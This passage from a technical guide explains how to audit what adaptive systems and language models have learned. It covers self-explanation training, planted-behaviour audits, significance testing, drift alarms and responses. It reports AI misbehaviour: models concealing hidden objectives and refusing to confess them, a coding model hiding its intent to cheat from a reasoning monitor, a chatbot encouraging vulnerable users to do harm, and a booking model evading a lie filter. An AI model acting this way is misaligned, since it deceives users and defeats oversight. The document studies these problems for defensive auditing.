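Researchers have also tried to train self-knowledge into models. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict properties of their own responses, and that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved their predictions on the kind of question the training covered. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so they partly described how they had behaved before it.

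Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can keep up with such changes under the right conditions. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested an answer, then removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed. These records supplied the correct reply to a second kind of question, which asked how the answer would change without the hint. Training then minimized

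E[−log p(e|q)] + λ × E[KL(p₀(y|x) ‖ p(y|x))].

In the first term, q is a question about the hint and e is the correct reply, so minimizing the term trains the model to explain itself. In the second, x is an ordinary question, y is an answer, and p₀ is the original model. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, so this term discourages changes in behaviour, and λ sets how strongly.

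The model's behaviour changed somewhat anyway. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training example described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% in a task about flattering users who describe a personal conflict, and 63% in one about refusing requests. With λ at 0, behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

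Guo and colleagues also taught the model new behaviour while it was learning to explain itself. They added nonsense questions with arbitrary answers to its training, but did not include explanations for them. The model correctly explained the effect of the hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A version that had never trained on the nonsense questions explained this behaviour no better than chance.

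Researchers disagree about how often the training examples need replacing. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that correct explanations can't be reused across models or training steps, because they depend on what the particular model does. Guo and colleagues reused the same explanations throughout, and even took them from a Llama model whose behaviour called for the same explanation as Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, which suggests that reuse can work, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also reports that fine-tuned models struggle to state influences they have correctly identified, so an explanation may leave out an influence that the model had identified.

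Guo and colleagues may have succeeded because their questions were narrow. Each question was about one hint in one prompt, and so about something the network computes while it processes that prompt. When the researchers altered activations in ways that changed the answer, the explanation usually shifted in the same direction. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network contains a rate across many situations, which would explain why training on such rates transfers so poorly.

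A shop could work around this by asking narrow questions and counting the replies. For each of 1,000 emails to lapsed customers, it could ask the model whether the line would still name a deadline if the customer were a regular. It could also change the customer field and have the model write the line again, which takes little time and doesn't depend on a self-explanation that may be wrong. Trained explanations are more attractive for an agent whose tasks take hours to repeat, although the evidence so far comes from short tasks with a single known cue.

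Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a useful source, but it is becoming less so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### Explanations from an outside model

An outside model may not be at much of a disadvantage for lacking access to the weights. Blandfort and Pawar gave records of a model's past behaviour both to that model and to Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each to predict the model's behaviour in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. The useful information was in the records, and the model had no special advantage in reading its own.

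Without such records, an outside model has to rely on its existing assumptions about customers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* tested how reliable these assumptions are with 2,892 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive. The headlines in each pair introduced the same article with the same image, but their click rates differed significantly. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click on, then trained it on clicks from earlier experiments. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, which headline had the higher click rate. In the last column of the table, a negative number means headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one.

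| Source of the choice | Correct choices | Correlation with a question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' actual clicks | – | −0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% | +0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% | −0.072 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% | −0.176 |

When asked, Qwen3-8B did little better than chance, and it favoured question headlines although they lowered clicks among Upworthy's readers. Random mistakes could have moved its correlation towards zero but not reversed the sign, so the model had a consistent bias towards questions. Opus got the direction right but underestimated the effect by more than half. In one pair, both models picked a Batman headline ending in "What gives?", which 0.27% of viewers clicked, over a statement on the same subject, which 1.20% clicked.

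Using a larger model or prompting more carefully did not close the gap. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters chose correctly 83.2% of the time, well ahead of Opus. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% even when its prompt included the ten most similar pairs from earlier tests, with their winners. The wording of the question mattered for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 61.4% of the time when asked which headline had the higher click rate, but only 51.1% when asked which it would click on. An operator who wants a prediction should therefore ask how the audience will behave, not which headline the model would choose.

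The trained model's advantage depends on the kind of behaviour. On news clicks, Sonnet did as well as a trained 8B model when both were given the reader's earlier clicks. Training brought no confirmed improvement on video watch time. The headline results also come only from Upworthy pairs with a clear winner. Still, they show that a model's confident generalisations about what attracts readers can be wrong for a particular audience.

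The study tested choices rather than written explanations, but the same assumptions presumably shape both. A model that assumes questions attract clicks is likely to attribute a question headline's win to the question and its loss to something else. Its explanation may be fluent but only repeat common opinion about marketing. Hightouch's guess that Generation Z finds a tone too formal could easily be such an explanation.

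The trained 8B model predicts clicks far better, but it learned to choose headlines, not to explain its choices. An operator who wants a description of what it learned would need to derive one from its scores or weights, or look for patterns in the headlines it chooses.

The shop can check a chatbot's explanation by asking for it in two separate conversations, once with the real results and once with the results for the two subject lines swapped. The chatbot might explain the real results by saying that deadlines prompt lapsed customers to act, and the swapped results by saying that lapsed customers distrust pressure. If it states both explanations with equal confidence, the explanation adds nothing to the figures, and the shop should treat it only as an idea to test.

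## Testing whether a reported hypothesis is true

Before the shop acts on a hypothesis like this, it has to check whether the system uses the pattern, whether customers really respond that way, and whether enough sales depend on it to matter. A hypothesis can pass one of these checks and fail another. The table shows invented results for 20,000 emails.

| Hypothesis | Does the system act on it? | Is it true of customers? | Does it matter for sales? |
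|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed customers buy more after a line that names a deadline | Yes, 90% of them get such a line | No, in a randomized test they bought less | Yes, it costs about 16 purchases |
| Regular customers buy more after a line that names a product they have bought before | No, the system has no data on past products | Yes | Not yet, since no email depends on it |
| Buyers of gift cards buy more after a line about gifts | Yes | Yes | Hardly, it governs only 200 emails |

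With these results, the shop should stop sending the deadline lines, give the system customers' past purchases, and leave the gift lines alone.

### Predicting choices from the report alone

To find out whether the system acts on its reported hypotheses, the shop can set aside some of the system's choices, give the report to someone who hasn't seen them, and count how many that person predicts correctly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 720 copies of a small language model, which they had fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten attributes in the question. One language model saw ten of a copy's answers and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second model used that guess to predict the copy's answers to 90 new questions, and the score was the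 share it predicted correctly.

When someone other than the writer makes the predictions, the score depends on the report's text. The analyst who wrote the shop's report might predict well from memory even if the report were too vague to help anyone else.

A score also needs a baseline. If only 10% of the shop's customers are lapsed, someone who always predicts the plain line will be right 82% of the time without reading the report. Someone who uses the report to predict the urgent line for lapsed customers and the plain line for regular customers will be right 90% of the time. Nobody can do better without knowing the system's random draws, so the report gives the largest possible improvement over the baseline, 8 percentage points.

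If the predictor is a language model, the shop should also have it predict without the report. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that another model gave to texts, such as the profession in a short biography. On several datasets, the predictions matched the other model's labels over 70% of the time, with no explanation and no examples of those labels. The other model had labelled half the test cases wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To score over 70%, the predictors must have given the same wrong label in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong. Explanations improved the scores only slightly.

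A language model could similarly guess that lapsed customers get the urgent line because marketers often do that. Hiding the lines behind the letters A and B may not prevent this. When Poché and colleagues hid the labels this way, the best-scoring explanations revealed which code stood for which label. The researchers recommend testing more cases where the model being explained makes mistakes, since these show what is peculiar to it. The shop could include more customers for whom the system's choice would surprise a marketer.

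Zhong and colleagues also trained some copies to explain their rule correctly, others to give a confident but false explanation, and others to give none. When the explanations were correct, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting the model's internals. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each attribute affects the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

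They also proved a limit on what such a tool can add. With the best possible use of the evidence,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information the tool provides about the model's choice beyond the observed choices and the explanation. An expensive analysis that only repeats what the log already shows has I = 0, so it can't improve anyone's predictions.

### Changing one feature

A hypothesis can predict a system's choices well and still name the wrong feature. If most lapsed customers are over 60, the statement "the system sends older customers urgent lines" will predict many choices correctly. An analyst can check it by changing only the age in the system's input and seeing whether the choice changes. In the shop's bandit, changing the customer field from lapsed to regular lowers the chance of an urgent line from 90% to 10%, while changing the age has no effect.

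The edited record has to remain plausible. If the system also uses the date of the last purchase, an analyst who changes only the status field could create a lapsed customer who bought something yesterday. That combination will never have appeared in the system's data, so its choice may reveal little about how it treats real customers. The analyst should then change both fields together and report them as one feature.

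A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the analyst has to run each version of the prompt many times. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but it could return numbers higher than "max". When the researchers' investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

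The agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of 13 points, so a small shift may be chance. They trusted only the measured effects of the edits, not the agent's written explanations, many of which they expected to be partly wrong. A hypothesis report should therefore include the result of each edit next to the sentence it supports. The rewrites that He and colleagues used for preference models are edits of this kind, and over half of the proposed explanations failed when tested with them.

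### Planting a preference to see whether the report finds it

Prediction and editing test the hypotheses in the report but don't identify what the analyst missed. To test for omissions, the shop can plant a preference in a copy of its system. It could run the copy on simulated customers and make regular customers in one region twice as likely to buy after a line that mentions free returns. Once the copy has learned to favour such lines there, an analyst who doesn't know about the planted preference writes a hypothesis report from the copy's log.

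Researchers use the same design to test audits of language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the reward model that scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors identified the objective.

AI agents can repeat such a test, unlike people, who can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It identified the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this test while developing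 the agent. Another agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to pick them out by reviewing many suspicious conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and further training had taught it not to admit this. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table compares some of these sets. With the three most successful sets, an auxiliary language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

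| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access required | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
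| Summaries of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

Access to the internals helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could supply the first words of many of the model's answers, which requires no access to the internals.

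Some misses happened even though the agent had the evidence. The summaries directly described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent misread this as flattery. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used that option.

The scoring was also lenient, because the agent made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any one was right. A hypothesis report with one true entry and nine false ones would have passed. The shop should count the false entries too, and also test some copies with no planted preference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examining a model with no planted behaviour correctly reported that there was none in only about half of its attempts.

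Partly correct entries need separate marks because a claim may name the right variables and still be wrong about the conditions, direction or size. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with 351 planted mechanisms, warns of this problem. For example, a report that correctly links free returns to sales but names the wrong region would lead a shop to write to the wrong people.

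### Making the planted preference realistic

How researchers plant a behaviour greatly affects how easy it is to find. Across all tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

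In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in models, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the success of four interpretability techniques still varied widely with the training method. Habits mixed into a model's normal training, as might happen in practice, were often harder to find than habits added afterwards.

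Crude training can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. They planted the same rules with a different training method, which restored much of the lost quality. One interpretability technique tended to improve most on the models whose chat quality had recovered most. A technique's poor result on a damaged model may therefore be due to the damage rather than the technique.

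Wang and colleagues propose checking that the behaviour appears with its trigger and disappears without it, and that the copy otherwise resembles the original. If training has changed a copy too much, they move its weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Here W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the weights after planting, and q is between 0 and 1. Lowering q reduces the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour. In the shop's simulation, the copy should favour free-returns lines only in the chosen region and treat everyone else as the original does.

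Results from even a realistic copy with a planted behaviour may not carry over to the system itself. Karvonen and colleagues took three tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours and tested whether they helped an AI agent predict how edits would change natural behaviours. None did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. An analysis that passes a planting test may therefore still miss real preferences. A failed test is more informative, because an analysis that misses a simple planted preference will probably miss subtler real ones.

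### How much data a claim about customers needs

To test whether a hypothesis is true of customers, the shop needs messages it assigned at random, and usually a lot of them. If p is the normal response rate and δ the smallest difference worth detecting, each version needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

people. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

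Suppose 1.5% of readers click on a headline, and an editor wants to detect a 10% relative lift, to 1.65%. Then δ is 0.0015, and n, the number of views needed per version, is 16 × 0.015 × 0.985/0.0015², or about 105,000. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that Upworthy's versions averaged only 3,569 views, with a click rate of 1.52%, and that Upworthy didn't calculate in advance how much traffic a test needed.

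A single Upworthy test of average size would detect this lift only about 8% of the time. The observed difference would have to exceed 0.56 percentage points to be significant, almost four times the true difference of 0.15. Any significant result would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect, and about one in twelve such results would point in the wrong direction.

An analyst can pool about 30 tests that each compare a headline that has the reported pattern to one that doesn't. The analyst must compare headlines only within each test, because some articles attract more clicks than others whatever the headline. If the pattern helps some articles and hurts others, the analyst will need more tests.

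Purchases are rarer than clicks, so detecting a change in them takes even more data. At 4 purchases per 1,000 emails, the shop would need about 400,000 emails per line to detect a 10% lift. Testing its urgent line takes only 12,000 per line because the effect in question is a doubling, from 2 to 4 purchases per 1,000. A small shop can therefore test for large effects, but it will never confirm most small ones.

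### Testing fifty candidates at once

If an analyst tests 50 false hypotheses at the 5% level, 2.5 will pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the tests are independent. A report that contains only the hypotheses that passed gives readers no way to tell these chance results from real findings.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues applied to their 20 headline patterns and Sengupta and colleagues also use. With 50 candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. At this stricter threshold, the headline test would need about 225,000 views per version to keep its 80% power.

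The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The analyst ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.001, and accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false findings among those accepted is at most 5%. This procedure is a sensible choice if the shop will retest each finding before spending money on it, but Bonferroni is safer if the shop will act immediately.

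Both corrections work only if the analyst counts every pattern examined. If the analyst looked at 50 patterns, dropped 40 that seemed weak and tested the other 10 on the same data, the number of tests is still 50.

### Why the system's own log is biased

An adaptive system keeps sending what has done well so far, which distorts ordinary averages even when customers are all alike. Suppose each of the shop's subject lines has a true rate of 4 purchases per 1,000 emails. The system sends each new line to 1,000 customers, drops it if it brings fewer than 4 purchases, and otherwise sends it to 9,000 more.

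Chance alone makes the system drop 43% of the lines, and the recorded rate for those lines averages 2.2 per 1,000. The lines it keeps average 4.1, close to the true rate of 4, because the 9,000 later emails mostly offset their lucky start. The average recorded rate across all lines is 3.3, well below the true rate. An analyst who compared the kept lines with the dropped ones would conclude that the kept lines sell almost twice as well, and might invent a reason, even though all the lines are equally good.

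A bandit that gradually phases out a weak line has a milder form of the same bias. Weighting each result by the logged probability can correct it, but not for a line the system has stopped sending.

According to Ye and colleagues, a test giving each headline a fixed share of traffic produces unbiased estimates if it has enough traffic, but it wastes views on weak headlines. A bandit wastes fewer views but may settle on an inferior headline when traffic is limited. Their method starts a bandit from a language model's predictions, which gets more clicks but doesn't make the bandit's log easier to analyse.

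The shop can get most of both advantages by choosing subject lines at random for some customers. Suppose it randomly picks 10% of its lapsed customers and tosses a coin for each one's subject line, whatever the system has learned. For these customers, ordinary averages and significance tests are valid again. The system may still learn from their purchases, as long as it doesn't influence which subject line they get.

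Reserving this traffic loses the shop few sales. Of the 10,000 lapsed customers, 1,000 would be in the reserved group, and 500 of those would get the plain line, compared with about 100 under the system's policy. If the urgent line sells 2 more per 1,000 emails, the shop loses less than one purchase. But 500 emails per line is very little evidence, and the shop would need 24 such rounds to reach 12,000 per line. It should keep a small reserve permanently and run a larger temporary test when an important decision depends on the answer.

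### Weighing the effect against the traffic

Multiplying the size of a hypothesis's effect by the number of emails it governs shows how much it matters. If the shop's urgent line adds 2 purchases per 1,000 emails and the hypothesis governs 8,000 emails, it accounts for 16 of the shop's 156 purchases. A line about gifts that triples sales to buyers of gift cards, from 4 to 12 per 1,000 emails, would look far more impressive in a report, but if the hypothesis governs only 200 emails, it adds fewer than 2 purchases.

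The same multiplication applies to the uncertainty. The interval for the urgent line ran from 3.4 fewer purchases per 1,000 to 4.1 more, so the line might be losing the shop as many as 27 purchases or gaining it as many as 33. That range is wide enough to justify a test. For the gift line, it would take about 4,000 emails to gift-card buyers, or 20 rounds, to confirm an effect of fewer than 2 purchases a round, so the shop can reasonably leave it untested.

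An analyst can count the emails a hypothesis governs in minutes, so it makes sense to do this first and save the slower tests for hypotheses that govern many emails. But a sales figure doesn't measure harm, so a strategy like that of Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which encouraged vulnerable users to do harm, needs testing even if it governs little traffic.

### Accepting or rejecting a report

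The shop can set these conditions before it relies on a hypothesis report:

1. Readers who have seen only the report predict held-out choices better than the same readers without it, and better than anyone who always names the most common option.
2. Changing the feature named in an entry, and nothing else, moves the system's choice in the stated direction.
3. The analyst finds most of the preferences planted in copies of the system, and reports few in copies that have none.
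4. Each claim about customers comes from randomly assigned messages, and the report gives the amount of data, the number of candidates tested and the corrected threshold.
5. Each entry gives the number of emails it governs and the purchases at stake, with an interval.

A new system may not have enough purchases to meet the fourth condition. The shop can still accept the report as a description of the system, as long as it labels the claims about customers as untested.

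An analyst can often recognize a bad report before running a test. For example, "The system has learned what engages lapsed customers" would be equally true if the system sent them plain subject lines or urgent ones, so nothing the system chose could contradict it. The analyst should rewrite such a sentence to name the subject lines and the customers, or delete it.

A report with no failed hypotheses is also suspicious. Even if an analyst tested 20 true hypotheses, each with 80% power, all 20 tests would succeed only about 1% of the time. A perfect record more likely means the analyst left out the failures or chose the hypotheses after seeing the results.

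Finally, a report can be precise and accurate without helping readers predict what the system will do. If they can predict next week's emails just as well without the report's open rates, attribute rankings and customer profiles, they have learned nothing from it about what the system learned.

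## Scheduling reports, detecting change and acting on findings

Even a report that passes these tests becomes wrong once the system learns something new. How often the shop should repeat the report depends on how fast the system changes and how long it takes to collect enough data.

The shop can measure the speed of change by comparing snapshots of its system. Suppose the system now uses dozens of customer fields. Each week, an analyst runs the same 1,000 customer records through the current version and the version from the last report, and counts how many customers would get a different preferred line. If the shop wants to know before a tenth of its emails follow a new strategy, the next report is due when the count approaches 100. If the count grows by 20 a week, that takes about five weeks. The comparison doesn't depend on customers' responses, so it also suits a product like Cursor's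 code-suggestion model, which can change every two hours. A recommender retrained monthly needs a report after each retraining and none in between.

The amount of data a claim requires also limits how often it is worth updating. Detecting a 10-point change in the share of urgent lines takes about 400 emails per period, which the shop may send in a day. Its test of the urgent line takes 24,000 emails, or about five weeks at 5,000 lapsed customers a week. The shop could therefore report its strategy weekly and update its claims about customers quarterly, with a date on each claim.

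Whatever the schedule, the shop should produce an extra report when it changes the reward, adds an option or a customer field, or switches to a new version of the language model that writes its lines. It should do the same when someone else changes what the reward measures, as Apple did when its mail software began loading images automatically, or when a metric outside the reward, such as unsubscribes, rises sharply. Medicine doesn't seem to have a settled list of such events either. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for comments from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks companies what prompts them to evaluate a device more intensively.

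### Alarms for changes in learned patterns

Between reports, software can check a few pattern measures every day and raise an alarm when they move unusually. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes a method the shop could adapt. It first converts each metric into a number of standard deviations above or below its recent average, taken over the last 80 observations. It then combines the metrics into five scores, for efficiency, robustness, safety, users' experience and economic impact. For each score S, it keeps a smoothed average,

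θₜ = λSₜ + (1 − λ)θₜ₋₁,

with λ at 0.25, and raises an alarm if the score differs from this average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

A second alarm considers all five scores together. If **S** is the list of scores, μ their usual averages and Σ a matrix of how they usually vary together, the method calculates

D² = (**S** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**S** − μ)

and raises an alarm when D² exceeds 15.1. Five normally distributed scores would exceed that value by chance 1% of the time.

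Shukla's scores measure how well an agent performs, but the same calculation works for any five numbers. To track what its agent has learned, the shop could use the share of lapsed customers who get an urgent line, the same share for regular customers, the share of lines that name a deadline, the share that name a discount, and the value gain of the customer field.

The joint alarm can detect changes that look ordinary in each measure alone. Suppose the shares of urgent lines and of lines with deadlines usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² for the pair is 2.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² is 22.5, which exceeds the 1% threshold of 9.2 for two measures. The system may have started to write urgent lines without deadlines, which would let the shop tell the two ideas apart.

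With one check a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means three or four false alarms a year if the days are independent. Weekly checks would give about one every two years, and hourly checks more than one a week. Neighbouring days are not independent, because a sale lasts several days, so false alarms will tend to cluster. The 1% also assumes that the shop knows how its measures normally vary. If it estimates this from the previous 80 days with the ordinary formula, the rate is closer to 2%, or seven or eight false alarms a year. Shukla uses a more stable estimate, which should reduce the problem, and advises operators to calibrate the settings during a quiet period.

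The smoothed average can miss slow changes because it follows the measure. If a share rises by r points a day, the gap between the share and its average settles at r(1 − λ)/λ, which is 3r when λ is 0.25. In the earlier example, subject lines with deadlines rose from 20% to 50% of emails between week 1 and week 8, or about 0.6 points a day. The gap would stay below 2 points, while chance alone would move the share by more than 1 point a day. The standard deviation would also grow as the trend filled the 80-day window. An alarm set at three standard deviations would almost certainly miss the change. The comparison with the last reported snapshot is a better safeguard because the snapshot stays fixed.

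Shukla tested the method on simulated agents that modernized software, checked data and drafted credit memos. The table shows the average results for one type of planted fault, in which agents drifted from their goal.

| Method | Seconds until detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits for each metric | 12.3 | 4.5% |
| Smoothed averages only | 9.8 | 2.8% |
| Joint alarm only | 10.1 | 3.1% |
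| Both | 5.6 | 0.9% |

The combination did best, but its low false-alarm rate depends on how many faults it is set to catch. When Shukla set it to catch 95% of all faults, the false-alarm rate rose to 7.5%, or about 27 false alarms a year with daily checks. Fixed limits had a false-alarm rate of 18.6% when catching the same share of faults.

Shukla collected two weeks of real logs from an office assistant, with 8,400 events that two people had checked for anomalies, but gives no separate results for them. The paper also puts the method's lead over fixed limits at 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of fault, although its table implies 6.7 seconds for goal drift. The calculations are standard and easy to check, but these experiments don't show how well the method would detect changes in what a system has learned.

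### Seven responses, from mildest to most severe

1. *Annotate.* The shop adds a note to the entry and leaves the system alone. This suits a change with a known and harmless cause, such as a real sale with a real deadline. The note needs an end date, or nobody will notice that the pattern outlasted the sale.
2. *Run a confirming test.* This makes sense when the evidence is weak, waiting does little harm and the result would change what the shop does.
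3. *Constrain an option.* The shop might limit urgent lines to one per customer per month. A limit works immediately, is easy to remove and doesn't require anyone to know why the system favours the line. But the system may find a substitute, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did when they filtered out its lies. A complete ban also ends the collection of evidence about the banned option.
4. *Correct the learned preference.* The shop can overwrite an estimate in a bandit, delete an agent's note or retrain a preference model on targeted examples. This is the right repair when the reward is sound and the system has drawn a false conclusion from it. If the conclusion was true, the system will relearn it. Suppose the shop lowers an estimate from 4 purchases per 1,000 emails to 2 and gives the new figure the weight of 1,000 emails. If the true rate is 4, another 1,000 emails will raise the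 estimate to about 3.
5. *Change the reward.* This is appropriate when the system has correctly learned what earns reward, but the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the urgent line brings 2 more purchases and 3 more unsubscribes per 1,000 emails. If the new reward subtracts c for each unsubscribe, the line loses its advantage once c exceeds 2/3. The change affects every other strategy too, and the shop has to recalculate old rewards before it can compare them with new ones.
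6. *Restore a snapshot.* OpenAI did this with its flattering GPT‑4o update. It's the best choice when harm is continuing and nobody knows the cause, because a previous version is at least familiar. The shop loses everything useful the system has learned since then, and the old version may no longer suit its customers. If the feedback hasn't changed, the restored system may also learn the same habit again.
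7. *Freeze learning.* The system keeps sending emails but stops updating its policy. A shop would do this if it could no longer trust the feedback, for example because a fault had recorded purchases against the wrong emails. Freezing preserves any bad strategy the system already has, so the shop may need to restore a snapshot first. It also gives up the reason for having an adaptive system, and the frozen policy gradually goes out of date.

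The responses are ordered by how much of the system's learning each one overrides, but they don't have to be used in that order. For example, a company that finds its chatbot encouraging vulnerable users to do harm should constrain it or restore a snapshot the same day, and run tests afterwards.

### The lapsed-customer hypothesis

The shop's hypothesis is that lapsed customers buy more after the urgent line. The evidence is weak and there is no sign of serious harm, so the shop chooses to run the confirming test planned in the entry. It will drop the hypothesis if the urgent line brings no more purchases than the plain one.

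Suppose that after five weeks, 12,000 urgent emails have led to 40 purchases and 12,000 plain ones to 52. The urgent line produced 1 fewer purchase per 1,000 emails, with a 95% interval from 2.6 fewer to 0.6 more. By the shop's rule, the hypothesis has failed. The test makes the original estimate of 2 extra purchases very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the urgent line loses sales.

The shop has no reason to change the reward on this evidence, since the system misjudged the urgent line from too few purchases. Banning the line would be excessive, because it may do no harm. The simplest correction is to add the test results to the system's own data. The urgent line then has 76 purchases from 21,000 emails (3.6 per 1,000) and the plain one has 54 from 13,000 (4.2 per 1,000). The system then starts sending the plain line to 90% of lapsed customers, without anyone overriding it.

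The email marketing manager, who owns the entry, marks the old hypothesis as overturned and records the date and the test. In the new entry, the manager should write that the shop has found no reliable difference between the lines, since the two estimates are close enough that their order could flip again. The manager also notes that the daily alarm will go off when the share of urgent lines falls by 80 points. If the share doesn't fall, something other than the estimates determines which lines are sent, such as a rule someone added by hand.

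### Keeping the report out of training

Once a company starts training its system on the measures in a report, the reported results can improve while the system stays just as bad. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 sales messages make false claims. A checking program catches 80% of false claims that are stated outright and 20% of those that are only implied. At first the model states all its false claims outright, so the report lists 80. If the company penalizes the model for each message the program flags, the model may learn to imply its false claims instead. The report then lists 20, a fall of 75%, although 100 messages are still misleading.

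*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in written reasoning. The researchers had one language model read another's reasoning during coding tasks to detect cheating. The monitor worked well until they made its verdicts part of the reward. With enough training, the coding model learned to hide its intention to cheat while still cheating at a significant rate.

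The safest rule is that no measure in the hypothesis report should automatically enter the reward or filter the training data. Gilbert and colleagues' oversight metrics follow the same principle. A company should also be wary of repeatedly choosing the snapshot with the best report, because that selects for good scores even if no training uses them. An agent that learns from notes shouldn't be able to read the report, or it may start acting on the hypotheses because it read them there.

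Keeping the report completely separate from changes to the system would make it useless, since the company reads it to decide what to change. A reasonable compromise is for a person to decide on each change and then check the result using a method that played no part in the change. If the company retrains its model to reduce false claims, it could then have people read a new random sample of messages. A second checking program would be cheaper, but it might miss the same implied claims as the first.

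### Readers who trust too much or read too little

Readers can also misuse an accurate report. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) asked people to classify reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Reports like the shop's may carry a similar risk, since the three marketing professionals trusted a figure they couldn't define, and people preferred film profiles that their edits hadn't made more accurate.

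More detail can make this worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, which is also the purpose of a hypothesis report. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to consider. Both experiments involved single predictions rather than recurring reports, so the size of the effect on operators is unknown.

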